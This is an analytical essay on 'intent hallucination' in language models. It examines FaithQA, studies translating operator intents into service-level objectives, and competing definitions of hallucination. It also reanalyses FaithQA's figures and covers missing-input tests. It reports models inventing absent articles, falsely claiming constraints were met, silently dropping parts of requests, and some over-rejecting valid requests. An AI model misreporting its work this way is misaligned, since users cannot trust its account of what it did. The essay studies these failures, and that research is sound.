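Scoring an answer in FaithQA requires inferring from a list or a poem whether the model took each constraint into account. Some computer networking researchers have an easier task, because the answer they want from the model is itself a list of requirements. In their field, an "intent" is a goal that the operator of a computer system states in ordinary language. An operator might ask for a program to run on a machine near its users (the "edge", rather than a distant cloud data centre), with at least four processor cores and the lowest memory use. An LLM must translate this into service-level objectives, which are precise requirements that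 other software can enforce.

*Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026) introduces a set of 716 such requests for a small network of six machines. Of these, 521 are valid, meaning that an operator could reasonably make them. The model should reject the other 195, which are ambiguous, contradictory or garbled, or ask for something the system doesn't support. Each valid request comes with the correct list of requirements, which a program can compare with the model's list. A requirement only in the model's list is a false positive, and one only in the correct list is a false negative. In the notation of intent hallucination, the model's list is *Ĉ(q)* and the correct list is *C(q)*.

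From these counts they calculate precision, the share of the model's requirements that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct requirements that the model included. Their main measure, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An invented requirement lowers precision, and an omitted one lowers recall. Because matches must be exact, a requirement with a slightly wrong number counts as both a false positive and a false negative.

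When GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, received only instructions and data about the machines, 30.5% of its responses contained an unsupported requirement. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered this to 15.4%, but the share of responses with a wrong or missing value rose from 19.6% to 26.0%. Islam and Calheiros then tested their own system, in which the model first extracts the requirements, other components look up the current state of the machines, and ordinary code rejects anything unsupported or inconsistent. Unsupported requirements fell to 0.8% and value errors to 7.7%. Islam and Calheiros call all of these errors hallucinations. Requirements that the model left out entirely have no separate category and affect only recall, and therefore F1.

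Islam and Calheiros also passed the lists to software that chooses a machine, using only the 399 requests for which a suitable machine existed. The software failed to find a suitable machine 30.8% of the time with the best ordinary prompt, nearly always because no machine matched the mistranslated requirements. With their full system, it failed 2.1% of the time.

In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) tested ten small open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on the same 716 requests and separated hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. They count a requirement as hallucinated only if neither the request nor the data about the machines supports it. Writing "less than" instead of "at most", for example, is an ordinary mistake. For invalid requests, they used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to work out what the text did support.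 A human annotator checked 250 of the resulting labels, for both valid and invalid requests, and agreed with 93% of them.

One operator asked only for processor use below 40%, but a Qwen model added that the program had to run at the edge. This hallucination is close to what Hao, Yu and You call misinterpretation. Another request was for the machine with the lowest memory use. The model picked the right machine but reported its storage use, 18%, instead of its memory use, 34.27%. It had understood the request but misreported the supplied data, so this is a context-grounded hallucination. On valid requests, eight of the ten models made the second kind of error more often than the first, and a single hallucination rate counts both.

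When given examples and told to reason step by step, the best model, Gemma-4-E4B, hallucinated in only 0.8% of its responses, or about six of 716. It reproduced the complete list of requirements for 87.9% of the 521 valid requests, so it got about 63 lists wrong. Nearly all of those lists must therefore have left something out or contained an ordinary mistake, errors that the hallucination rate doesn't count.

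Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models that reject invalid requests reject valid ones too, which FaithQA could not measure. Without step-by-step reasoning, no model rejected any of the 521 valid requests. With it, the most cautious model rejected 6.9%. The best models rejected up to 191 of the 195 invalid requests and hardly any valid ones. But models often translated whatever they could of an invalid request. Across all models and prompts, 3,351 of the 7,800 answers to invalid requests contained requirements. The most common such answer kept only a location and dropped the rest of the request without saying so. In 363 answers to contradictory requests, the model wrote down both halves of the contradiction.

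The results depended heavily on wording. Without examples in the prompt, rejection rates for invalid requests ranged from 0% to 80%, and every model did better with examples and reasoning. When Ahmed and colleagues rewrote the requests with small talk, reordered conditions or typing errors, rejection rates fell by up to 18.8 percentage points in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. FaithQA's omission tasks gave each model only the request, so a different prompt might also have changed the rates on those tasks considerably.

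Even in a narrow task like this one, *C(q)* can be disputed. Twelve of the requests ask for a program to run both at the edge and in the cloud, and the data set labels them contradictory. Yet the validation code in *Intent Engine* merges the two locations into "both", which is one of its permitted settings. Without examples or reasoning, no model rejected any of the twelve, which would be correct if "both" is a valid reading of the requests.

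Translating a request is also easier than fulfilling it, as Kruthof's experiment with research proposals showed. The networking studies measure only whether a model can write the constraints down correctly, while other software enforces them.

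## Is intent hallucination a new kind or an old one renamed?

The term "intent hallucination" dates from 2025, but Huang and colleagues had already listed "instruction inconsistency" as a type of hallucination in 2023. Other researchers would call the same failure an instruction-following error and reserve "hallucination" for false or unsupported claims.

### The case for a separate kind

Hao and colleagues argue that the usual checks miss intent hallucination. They compare two factually accurate lists of explorers, only one of which meets the requirement that the explorers come from Spain. A fact-checker would pass both lists. Checking them against documents wouldn't help either, because the user supplied none. Some earlier methods considered the request, but Hao and colleagues say these methods treated it as a whole, which gives only a coarse judgement.

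This failure does need its own check. A grader can't tell that the first list fails without reading the request, however much they know about the world. A habit of sticking to the supplied material can also conflict with an instruction. If a user attaches an article and asks for a summary without any statistics, a summary that correctly quotes the article's statistics agrees with the article but breaks the instruction. A single faithfulness score would then have to average a pass and a fail.

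*HalluScan* (2026) treats "instruction hallucination", where an answer breaks an explicit requirement in the prompt, as a separate category from factual and faithfulness hallucination. It describes this category as more recently recognised and less studied than the other two.

Intent hallucination needs a separate check, but that doesn't make it a new discovery. The survey by Huang and colleagues had already separated departures from the instruction from departures from the supplied context, and placed both under faithfulness. Hao and colleagues cite the survey as a general source on hallucination, but their review of related work doesn't mention instruction inconsistency.

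### Was FaithQA the first?

The abstract of *Beyond Facts* calls FaithQA the first hallucination benchmark "that goes beyond factual verification", which is wrong as worded. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark unsupported words in summaries whether or not the words were true. Later benchmarks also checked outputs against documents rather than facts about the world, including RAGTruth (2023) for retrieval-augmented generation and FaithBench (2024) for summaries. *Beyond Facts* itself cites RAGTruth and FaithEval, which tests whether models stay faithful to retrieved documents when the evidence is contradictory or doesn't answer the question.

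In their review of related work, Hao and colleagues make the narrower claim that FaithQA is, to their knowledge, the first benchmark to assess non-factual hallucinations "from a query-centric perspective". That wording excludes the document benchmarks, but InfoBench (2024) is harder to exclude because it tests instruction-following by breaking each request into parts. They list it among benchmarks for detecting hallucination and object that these mainly concern facts or need manual annotation, but the objection about facts doesn't apply to InfoBench.

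FaithQA was the first hallucination benchmark to check answers against the request only if InfoBench, which did so earlier, doesn't count as one. In that case, FaithQA was first mainly because Hao and colleagues called the failure a hallucination. They also added an automatic score and thousands of requests with missing material, which are more substantial contributions than the claim in the abstract.

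### Instruction inconsistency in the surveys

Huang and colleagues divide faithfulness hallucination into instruction inconsistency, context inconsistency and logical inconsistency. In their example of instruction inconsistency, a user asks the model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true and answers the quoted question, but the user wanted a translation.

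They include such cases because developers train LLMs to follow instructions and people increasingly use them that way, so an answer should be consistent with the instruction as well as the context. The two can also be hard to tell apart. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, combine the instruction and the context into one input for their hallucination detector because people often don't separate them in their prompts.

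Huang and colleagues limit their category to "unintentional misalignment with non-malicious user instructions", so a model that refuses a dangerous request on safety grounds does not count as hallucinating. Hao and colleagues make no such exception, so intent hallucination is the broader category in this respect. Huang and colleagues' restriction is sensible, but applying it requires judging why the model departed from the instruction, which the answer alone may not reveal.

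The category also fits awkwardly with the rest of the survey. The survey's abstract describes hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", but a correct statement about Paris is factual. Huang and colleagues seem to have widened what counts as hallucination without updating their general description.

The survey's single example of instruction inconsistency is a model doing the wrong task. Xu and colleagues, who build on the survey, divide instruction inconsistency into two of their 11 categories. In task type inconsistency, the model does a different task, such as removing duplicates from a list of numbers when the user asked for their sum. In task requirement inconsistency, it does the right task but misses a requirement such as length, format, subject or tone. Most of the omissions in FaithQA would belong to this second category.

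| Group | Categories in *HAD* |
|---|---|
| Instruction | wrong task type; unmet task requirement |
| Supplied context | contradiction of the input; baseless information; information omission |
| Within the answer | self-contradiction; structural incoherence |
| Contradiction of facts | factual recall error; factual inference error |
| Fabrication of facts | fabricated entity; fictional attribution |

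Xu and colleagues use "information omission" to mean leaving out content from the supplied text, whereas Hao and colleagues use "omission" to mean leaving out a requirement. An example of information omission is when a user asks the model to correct the grammar of a sentence about a dog barking at its foe, and the model returns "The dog barked loudly" without mentioning the foe.

Xu and colleagues are explicit that an answer that fails to meet a requirement can be true. To build their data, they had GPT-4o insert one error of a chosen type into a correct answer. Under their guidelines, an answer with an unmet requirement should otherwise agree with the input and with general world knowledge. They therefore count an answer as a hallucination even if its only fault is being too long.

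More recent work also treats the failure as a kind of unfaithfulness. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use the term "input confliction" for text that contradicts the instruction or query. They mention a model that was supposed to summarise an article at a particular place in the prompt but summarised a different passage.

Yang and colleagues also describe a close parallel to FaithQA in image generation. Some benchmarks give an image model a description containing several concepts, then have a second model answer one question about the picture for each concept. A concept missing from the picture counts as a hallucination, and so does a concept in the picture that the description never mentioned. The first corresponds closely to omission, and the second to the invented requirements in misinterpretation.

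### Two formal definitions compared

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, give the fullest formal version of the view that a broken instruction is a faithfulness hallucination. They write *I(q)* for the set of instructions or constraints that the request *q* contains, explicitly or implicitly. With *r* for the model's answer and ⊭ for "does not satisfy", their condition for a faithfulness hallucination is

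∃ *i* ∈ *I(q)* such that *r* ⊭ *i*

An answer that leaves even one instruction unmet counts as an intent hallucination. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks when Joe Biden took office as president and which opponent he defeated. An answer that gives the correct date but omits the opponent is a hallucination, although they consider it a lesser one than an answer that addresses neither question. They say that every statement in an answer with an intent hallucination can be true.

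*I(q)* has nearly the same role as Hao and colleagues' *C(q)*, the set of constraints in the request, but the two definitions compare these sets with different things.

| | Hao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hallucination | the model works from a different set of constraints, *Ĉ(q)* | the answer fails an instruction in *I(q)* |
| Implicit requirements | mostly left out | included |
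| Unrequested additions | count | count only if they break an instruction |
| A nine-word line where the user asked for eight | depends on the cause | counts |

Li and colleagues' definition can be applied without knowing how the model arrived at its answer. If the model ignores "from Spain" but happens to name only Spaniards, the answer passes. Under Hao and colleagues' formula, the model still worked from the wrong constraints, though nobody could tell from the list.

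In practice the difference nearly disappears, because Constraint Score checks only the constraints in *C(q)* and doesn't penalize additions. If *C(q)* and *I(q)* contain the same requirements, an answer scores a perfect 10 exactly when it passes Li and colleagues' test. FaithQA's omission tasks therefore measure Li and colleagues' version of faithfulness hallucination more directly than intent hallucination as Hao and colleagues define it.

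Li and colleagues' formula can count a sensible reply as a hallucination. A reply that asks for a missing article fails the instruction to summarise it, so it counts as a hallucination unless *I(q)* is worded to allow for it. They also restate the condition in terms of single propositions, so that the model hallucinates if there is a requirement that no individual proposition in the answer satisfies. This version is worse than the first because it works for the question about Biden but not for requirements that concern the whole answer. No single statement in a poem makes every line eight words long, so even a perfect poem would fail. A list with one suitable explorer and two unsuitable ones might pass, because the suitable entry meets the condition.

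These two surveys appeared in the same year as FaithQA or later, so they don't show that anyone described the idea before Hao and colleagues, but Huang and colleagues' survey does. Li and colleagues' definition shows how little the two ideas differ when they are spelled out.

### The case against calling it hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods" and treats them as a special case of the errors language models make. In its opening example, three popular models each invent a title for a researcher's dissertation. A poem whose nine-word line breaks the prompt's instructions contains an error, but if it states nothing false, it isn't a hallucination by this definition.

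Liu and colleagues make this distinction because they regard a hallucination as a sign that the model has an inaccurate picture of the relevant world, whereas other errors can occur even when the picture is accurate. GPT-4o's list of explorers from Spain contains the second kind of error. It included Magellan, though his entry mentioned that he was born in Portugal, so the model had the fact but misused it. Calling this a hallucination suggests that the model lacked the information or made it up.

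There is also a risk that "hallucination" will come to mean any bad answer. Li and colleagues' most general definition counts any answer outside the set of acceptable answers to a request as a hallucination, which would include an arithmetic error. They concede that, taken literally, the definition also covers a correct answer whose wording differs from every answer in the set. Unmet requirements already have an established name. Xu and colleagues match their category "task requirement inconsistency" to the earlier term "instruction following failure".

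The main difficulty with this position is that answers often imply more than they state. If someone asks for explorers who were not born in England and gets a list of names, they will reasonably assume that nobody on it was born there. A model can also make the claim openly, as in the checklists from Kruthof's experiment that marked broken constraints as met. Answers with these false checklists contain a hallucination even by a strict definition. However, the hallucination is the claim of success, and a model could break the same constraint without making that claim.

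A strict definition can also include broken instructions. Kim and colleagues limit hallucination to confident errors, but they let researchers judge the error against a source, the facts or an instruction. They count a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. On this view, a poem with a nine-word line is a hallucination if the model presents it without comment, but not if the model warns that it may have miscounted. This compromise is reasonable because a user who sees the warning knows what to check. But Kim and colleagues' own procedure compares answers with a known correct answer, and they don't apply it to requests with many acceptable answers, such as poems.

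Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, so whether an ignored instruction counts depends on what "input" includes. Sometimes they refer to "user input" or the "input query", which would normally cover the instruction. But they also refer to "input context", and they point out that a task instruction doesn't necessarily come with any.

If "input" means only the context, a nine-word line falls outside their scheme, because it contradicts neither a supplied text nor the training data and isn't a factual error. This narrower reading fits their main examples, translation and summarisation, in which the model contradicts a source text or adds to it. They criticise Huang and colleagues' categories for confusing hallucination with factuality, but that criticism concerns facts, so it doesn't show how they would classify a failure to follow instructions.

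### Four answers under each definition

Four invented examples show where the definitions diverge:

- **Poem:** The user asks for eight words in every line, and one line has nine.
- **List:** The user asks for three European explorers who sailed round the world and were not born in England or Portugal. The answer names Juan Sebastián Elcano, Olivier van Noort and "Francis Drake, who was born in England".
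- **Absent article:** The user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the article. The model writes "Here is a summary of your article" and makes one up.
- **Translation:** The user asks for "Where is the station?" in Spanish and gets an accurate translation into French.

The table applies each definition to these answers. The verdicts are inferred from the definitions, and those for Hao and colleagues' definition follow the scoring in FaithQA rather than the formula.

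| Answer | Hao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | yes, omission | yes, unmet requirement | only if "input" includes the instruction | no |
| List | yes, omission | yes, unmet requirement | only if "input" includes the instruction | no |
| Absent article | yes, misinterpretation | yes, baseless information | yes | yes |
| Translation | yes, omission | yes, unmet requirement | only if "input" includes the instruction | no |

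The poem is the clearest example of a failure without a false claim. If the model had introduced it as "a poem with eight words in every line", Liu and colleagues' verdict would change to yes.

The list is harder to classify. Without the remark about Drake's birthplace, a reader could take his inclusion as a false claim that he was born somewhere else. The remark removes that impression, but Drake still doesn't belong on the list. Whether Liu and colleagues' definition covers the version without the remark depends on whether a grader extracts implied claims as well as stated ones.

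All four definitions cover the absent article, because "your article" refers to something that doesn't exist and the summary has no source. Xu and colleagues have no category for missing input. The closest is baseless information, which would make the failure an error about the supplied context, whereas Hao and colleagues treat it as an error about the request. Bang and colleagues run a similar test by asking models about things that don't exist, such as a made-up animal species. The model should decline to describe them, but GPT-4o failed to do so 42% of the time.

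In the translation, the model does the right type of task in the wrong language, so Xu and colleagues would count it as an unmet requirement. In Huang and colleagues' example, the model does a different type of task, answering the question instead of translating it. Hao and colleagues' distinction is less helpful here, because the model has lost "Spanish" and added "French".

Of the four examples, the absent article best fits the word "hallucination", but it is also the least new. Maynez and colleagues' annotators would have marked an unsupported summary as hallucinated in 2020. As Hao and colleagues argue, the poem, the list and the translation pass checks against facts and documents, but researchers disagree about whether to call such failures hallucinations. Huang and colleagues had already done so in 2023.

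Intent hallucination is therefore best understood as a new name for a known failure, with a more detailed way of measuring it. Whether to call an omission a hallucination is a matter of convention, and the case for it is strongest when the answer states or implies that the requirement was met.

### What depends on the label

The label can affect who tries to fix the problem. Bang and colleagues distinguish two remedies, training a model to decline and supplying it with documents. Neither would have removed Drake from the list, because the answer already gave his birthplace correctly. A team that treats every hallucination as a lack of knowledge would be working on the wrong problem in a case like this.

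It also affects what users look out for. Most people will take a warning that a chatbot may hallucinate as advice to check its facts. Someone who does so will confirm that Drake was born in England and sailed round the world, and may forget that they asked to exclude people like him. Kim and colleagues consider confident errors more dangerous because nothing prompts the reader to check them. By that standard, the French translation is fairly harmless to anyone who can tell French from Spanish, while a broken condition in a long list could go unnoticed.

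The definition of hallucination affects published rates. The four answers above have a hallucination rate of 25% under Liu and colleagues' definition and 100% under Xu and colleagues'. Even researchers who agree on the categories can count differently. Li and colleagues find three types of hallucination in an answer about Biden's achievements that gets the year he took office wrong, contradicts itself and drifts away from the question. Xu and colleagues' detector assigns only one type to each answer, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

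Combining the types can also hide a rise in factual hallucinations. Li and colleagues report that training models to follow instructions can make them overconfident, which may lead to more factual hallucinations. If so, a combined rate could stay the same while a model gets better at following instructions but makes more factual errors.

A detector that works well on one type may also work poorly on another. Xu and colleagues' largest model, with 14 billion parameters, correctly labelled 83% of the answers with baseless information in their test set but only 44% of those with an unmet requirement. It may have flagged some of the rest as a different type of hallucination rather than missing them. The training data contained about half as many examples of unmet requirements as of baseless information, which could partly explain the gap. But the model correctly labelled 86% of the structurally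 incoherent answers, and that type had about as few training examples as unmet requirements.

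## Can an answer be true and still fail the request?

An answer can be accurate without being what the user asked for, and it can do everything the user asked while containing a false statement. Suppose a user writes "Name a Spanish explorer who sailed round the world". These invented answers cover the four combinations:

| | Meets the request | Fails the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Every statement is true** | "Juan Sebastián Elcano, who got home in 1522." | "Francis Drake, an Englishman who got home in 1580." |
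| **A statement is false** | "Juan Sebastián Elcano, who got home in 1532." | "Francis Drake, a Spaniard who got home in 1580." |

Elcano was Spanish and returned in 1522, so the answer that gives 1532 contains a factual hallucination but no intent hallucination. The answer that calls Drake an Englishman contains only an intent hallucination. Calling him a Spaniard adds a factual hallucination.

The answer with the wrong date for Elcano fulfills the request only because the user didn't ask for a date. If the user had asked when Elcano got home, 1532 would have failed the request too, because they would have wanted the right year. An answer that fully meets a request for information can be wrong only about things the user didn't ask for.

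How a grader words a constraint can weaken this link. The wrong year satisfies "the answer must give a year" but not "the answer must give the year he got home". Hao and colleagues have an LLM extract the constraints by filling in a template, but they let it choose the wording, so the same mistake could count against one answer and not another.

### False claims that nobody states

A model might also give an answer that isn't in the table, such as "Francis Drake, who got home in 1580". It contains no false statement, so a fact-checker who looked up each statement would pass it. But a user who asked for a Spanish explorer will reasonably conclude that Drake was Spanish.

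The same thing happens with any request for things that meet certain conditions. If the conditions are *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>k</sub>, and *c*(*e*) means that *e* meets condition *c*, then naming *e* in reply implies

*c*<sub>1</sub>(*e*) and *c*<sub>2</sub>(*e*) and … and *c*<sub>k</sub>(*e*)

If the model ignores a condition and names something that doesn't meet it, the answer falsely implies that the condition is met. The omission has then produced a factual error, even though no sentence in the answer states the false claim.

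Linguists call an unstated claim of this kind an implicature, and a speaker can cancel it by adding something that rules it out. Calling Drake "an Englishman" cancels the implicature about him, so the user learns nothing false and can cross him off the list.

*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has a similar rule for doubtful answers. It counts an incorrect answer as an error rather than a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty, because the model is not presenting the information as fact. For example, "Francis Drake, but I'm not sure he was Spanish" would count as an error. An incorrect answer that attributes the claim to other people, with a phrase such as "many people believe", still counts as a factual hallucination. The rule is about doubt rather than open admission, but it also makes the verdict depend on what the answer presents as true.

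Breaking a requirement about the answer itself need not make the answer false. If a user asks for a poem in which every line ends with the letter "w", and one line ends with "moon", the poem has the wrong form but tells the user nothing false about the world. Giving the user the poem arguably implies that it meets the requirement, just as naming Drake implies that he was Spanish, but the user can check this claim by reading the ends of the lines. The answer does contain a false statement if the model introduces the poem with "Every line ends with w".

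The two failures should therefore coincide much more often for some kinds of request than for others. In FaithQA, an answer that ignores a condition will usually imply something false if it is a list of facts, but not if it is a story or a poem.

An answer that breaks a requirement about quantity may or may not mislead the user. If a user asks for three explorers and gets two, the list is short, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the explorers. The form that Hao and colleagues gave their annotators includes a sample request about all the universities in Germany that offer computer science programs. If a model listed half of them, every entry would be correct, but the user would wrongly conclude that the rest offer no such program.

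It also matters whether a condition is a requirement or a preference. If the user had asked for "explorers, preferably Spanish", naming Drake would not imply that he was Spanish. Hao and colleagues restate the condition in their main example as "particularly from Spain", which could be read as a preference.

### Was the Magellan answer accurate?

In that example, GPT-4o named Magellan, an answer Hao and colleagues describe as "factually accurate yet hallucinated". GPT-4o correctly added that he was born in Portugal, so the answer does not imply that he came from Spain.

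It does not cancel the false implication that he sailed round the world. Magellan died in the Philippines in April 1521, and Elcano brought the only ship that completed the voyage back to Spain in September 1522. As a younger man, Magellan had sailed east as far as Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, so his separate voyages took him most of the way round. Many people also credit him with the circumnavigation because he led the expedition that achieved it. But he did not circumnavigate the globe in the usual sense, so an answer that presents him as someone who did is misleading.

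If implied claims count, the answer is therefore untrue and also fails the request. If GPT-4o took the request to mean explorers who sailed for Spain, the only error in Magellan's entry is the part that Hao and colleagues treat as correct.

The list that scores 9.3 despite ignoring the exclusion of people born in England or Portugal would score only 7.3 if the judge also marked the circumnavigation constraint as violated. The historical mistake would therefore lower the score about three times as much as ignoring the exclusion. Even checking an answer against the request can require factual knowledge. The judge receives only the request, the constraints and the answer, so whether it detects the mistake depends on GPT-4o's knowledge of Magellan.

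GPT-4o's answer about Midsummer is a clearer example of a true answer that fails the request. It doesn't help a reader who wanted a uniquely English festival, but it doesn't mislead them, because it includes the caveat that other countries celebrate Midsummer too. Hao and colleagues found that models tend to add such caveats when the wrong answer is famous, and suspect this is because training encourages models to explain their reasoning. They don't report how often models disclose an omission in this way.

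Their main example of misinterpretation has the same problem as the Magellan answer. They also label the summary of the missing article "factually accurate". Everything in the summary may be true, but the model falsely claims to be summarising the user's article.

### How many failed lists were also inaccurate?

Hao and colleagues ran a separate fact check on the lists in FaithQA. For each model and group of questions, they report the share of perfect lists, *p*. They also report a percentage that they define as the share of the remaining lists that were factually accurate, *f*. These two figures give a rough estimate of the overlap:

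Share that fails the request only = (1 − *p*) × *f*

Share that fails both = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

On easy history questions, 70% of GPT-4o's lists were perfect. Of the rest, 30% were accurate, so 9% of all its lists were accurate but failed the request, and 21% were inaccurate and also failed the request. On hard technology questions, 46% of Llama 3 8B's lists were perfect. Of the rest, 97.6% were accurate, so about 53% of all its lists were accurate but failed the request, and about 1% were inaccurate and also failed it.

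The table averages these estimates over the six groups of questions (culture, history and technology, each easy and hard), as percentages of all lists.

| Model | Meets the request | Fails the request only | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 24 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 47 | 17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 34 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46 | 49 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 26 | 37 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41 | 46 | 13 |
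| Mistral 7B | 20 | 54 | 26 |

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the six groups average 41% perfect lists, although the main results give 44%.

Taken at face value, the percentages mean that five of the seven models failed the request with accurate facts at least roughly twice as often as with inaccurate ones. This is surprising if naming something implies that it meets every condition, because nearly all the failed lists should then contain a false claim, except those in which the model admitted the mismatch or gave too few names. Either the fact check mostly ignored implied claims, or the percentages don't mean what the definition suggests.

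### Accurate failures, or failures that the check caught?

Hao and colleagues interpret the percentages in a way that conflicts with their own definition. They observe that larger models have lower percentages than smaller models from the same family. This is true in all six groups, both for GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini and for Llama 3 70B compared with Llama 3 8B. They conclude that fact-checking is less effective at catching the failures of larger models. By their definition, the opposite should follow, because if a smaller share of a model's failed lists is accurate, a larger share contains errors that a fact check could catch.

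Their conclusion makes sense only if the percentages are the share of failed lists that the fact check caught. On that reading, the values in the table's last two columns would swap. Llama 3 8B would fail only the request in 5% of its lists and both tests in 49%, so a fact check would catch nearly all its failures instead of hardly any.

The stated definition has some support, since it appears in both the description of the experiment and the caption to the results. But the numbers are more plausible if the two columns are swapped. Hao and colleagues write that larger models produce fewer factually incorrect answers, as one would expect. Under the stated definition, failed lists with factual errors make up 27% of GPT-4o's lists but 17% of GPT-4o mini's, and 9% of Llama 3 70B's but 5% of Llama 3 8B's. With the columns swapped, the larger models have the lower rates, with 24% for GPT-4o against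 47% for GPT-4o mini, and 34% for Llama 3 70B against 49% for Llama 3 8B.

Under the definition, a model with 8 billion parameters would also have got its facts right in nearly all its failed lists about obscure technology. A small model could perhaps do this by writing short answers with few claims to get wrong. Still, the swapped reading is probably right, because it matches both Hao and colleagues' interpretation and the result one would expect if the fact check counted implied claims. Hao and colleagues don't mention the fact check in the abstract of the conference version, and only the verdicts on individual lists could show which reading is right.

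The swap hardly matters for GPT-4o, because about half its failed lists would pass the fact check either way. But its percentages have another problem. If each group had 150 questions, 45 of GPT-4o's easy history lists failed, and its accuracy figure of 30.0% would mean 13.5 lists, which isn't a whole number. The figure does fit 21 lists out of 70, and 70 is also the percentage of perfect lists in that group. Four of the other five groups show the same pattern. On hard culture questions, for example, 36% of GPT-4o's lists were perfect, and its accuracy figure of 36.1% is 13 out of 36. Five matches out of six are unlikely to be a coincidence. The team may have tested GPT-4o on 100 questions per group and divided by the number of perfect lists instead of the number of failed ones. If so, the split between its two kinds of failure is unreliable.

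### What the fact check missed

Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer contained factual errors and whether it left out factual information that the request required. They ran this check five times per answer and kept the most consistent verdict. If GPT-4o reported a problem, they validated the verdict with a system that retrieves information from Wikipedia. In a manual review of 100 cases, 93 of the verdicts from the repeated check were consistent and correct. LLMs identified five of the other seven as false alarms, which left two wrong.

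The question about neglected information blurs the distinction the check was supposed to measure, between failing the request and getting the facts wrong. A list of two explorers instead of three could fail the factual check because the third is missing, even if everything in it is true. The same omission would then count as both kinds of error, making the overlap between them look larger than it is.

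Using Wikipedia could have the opposite effect, because the system looked up only the answers that GPT-4o had flagged. If GPT-4o accepted a false statement, the system never checked it against Wikipedia. This is a particular concern for GPT-4o's own lists, where the model had to detect its own errors, such as listing Magellan as a circumnavigator.

Hao and colleagues report accuracy only for lists that failed the request, so their results don't show how many of the perfect lists contained a false statement, such as a wrong date that the user hadn't asked for. Some perfect lists may also have named people who didn't meet the conditions, if GPT-4o wrongly judged that they did. FaithQA therefore gives an uncertain estimate of how many lists that failed the request were also false, and no estimate of how many false lists met the request.

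## How does intent hallucination relate to faithfulness to supplied material?

A misread request is fairly easy in principle to distinguish from a false statement about the world. Distinguishing it from unfaithfulness to the supplied material is harder, because the request usually determines what the material is for.

The hardest case is a summary of an article that the model never received. Suppose a user writes "Summarise the attached article about the first Moon landing" but forgets to attach it. The model replies "Here is a summary of your article. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969 and collected rock samples." Everything it states about the Moon is true, but the reply is wrong in several ways:

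- The model answered as if the request came with an article, which Hao and colleagues call misinterpretation, so the reply is an intent hallucination.
- Nothing in the prompt supports the facts in the summary, so it is also a context-grounded hallucination.
- "Here is a summary of your article" is a false statement. It concerns the prompt rather than the Moon, so anyone can check it by rereading the prompt. Anthropic's term for this is input hallucination.

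Small changes to the reply separate these failures. If the model left out the opening sentence and only stated the facts, it would make no explicit claim about an article, but the user would still assume that the facts came from one. If it wrote "There is no article attached, but here is what I know about the landing", the user would no longer assume this. The prompt still wouldn't support the facts, and the user still wouldn't have a summary, but they would know to attach the file. The false claim about the input therefore causes most of the harm, and a grader who records only "misinterpretation" or "unsupported content" will miss the difference between these replies.

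The request can determine what the model invents. In the FaithQA example, GPT-4o made up a third article that supported the first because the prompt described the third article that way.

### What models did when an article was missing

The models rarely gave a perfect answer on FaithQA's three-article tasks when one article was missing. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented the missing article in 83% of cases on culture, 95% on health and 81% on technology. The rates ranged from 50% to 84% for Mistral 7B and from 79% to 94% for the other models.

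The caption assigns these figures to the task of judging a response. That task never involves a third article, so this is probably the second of the two swapped labels in the appendix to *Beyond Facts*.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of the failed answers or of all answers. The caption describes them as types of hallucination, which suggests shares of the failed answers. But besides invention and "other", the categories include "Count", for answers in which the model doesn't clearly mention that it received only two articles. Hao and colleagues consider these answers to be "still following the prompt" and leave them out of the hallucination rate. For six of the seven models, the average share of "Count" answers is within about three percentage points of the share of perfect answers on the task of relating three articles. For Mistral 7B, the two figures are 23% and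 22%.

If these are the same answers, a model could pass by analysing two articles without saying that the third was missing, and some of FaithQA's perfect answers didn't say so. That would help explain why Mistral 7B, the weakest model on the omission tasks, had the highest share of perfect answers here. Such an answer could be true and fully supported by the two articles, but it covers less than the user requested. A user who doesn't notice will think the comparison included all three.

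The other breakdown with a swapped label covers the task of judging a response and gives some idea of which missing inputs models notice. Averaged over the seven models, the share of perfect answers was 30% when the response was missing, 13% when the query was missing and 10% when the article was missing. Every figure in the breakdown is a rounded multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably represents only 15 answers, and the averages for individual models don't match the main results. Still, six of the seven models did best when the response was missing. A model can't easily judge a response it doesn't have. A missing article may have been the easiest to overlook because a model could still compare the response with the query and write something that looked like a verdict.

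### Separate tests for missing input

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations.

The factual tests ask the model difficult questions without giving it web search or other tools. Graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so uncertain answers don't lower it. On Anthropic's own set of hard questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and 27.0% incorrectly, and was uncertain on 12.9%, for a net score of about 33.

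In the false-premise test, the user's question assumes something untrue. An invented example is "Why did Apollo 11 land in 1968 instead of 1969?" The model should reject the premise instead of explaining it, and Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time.

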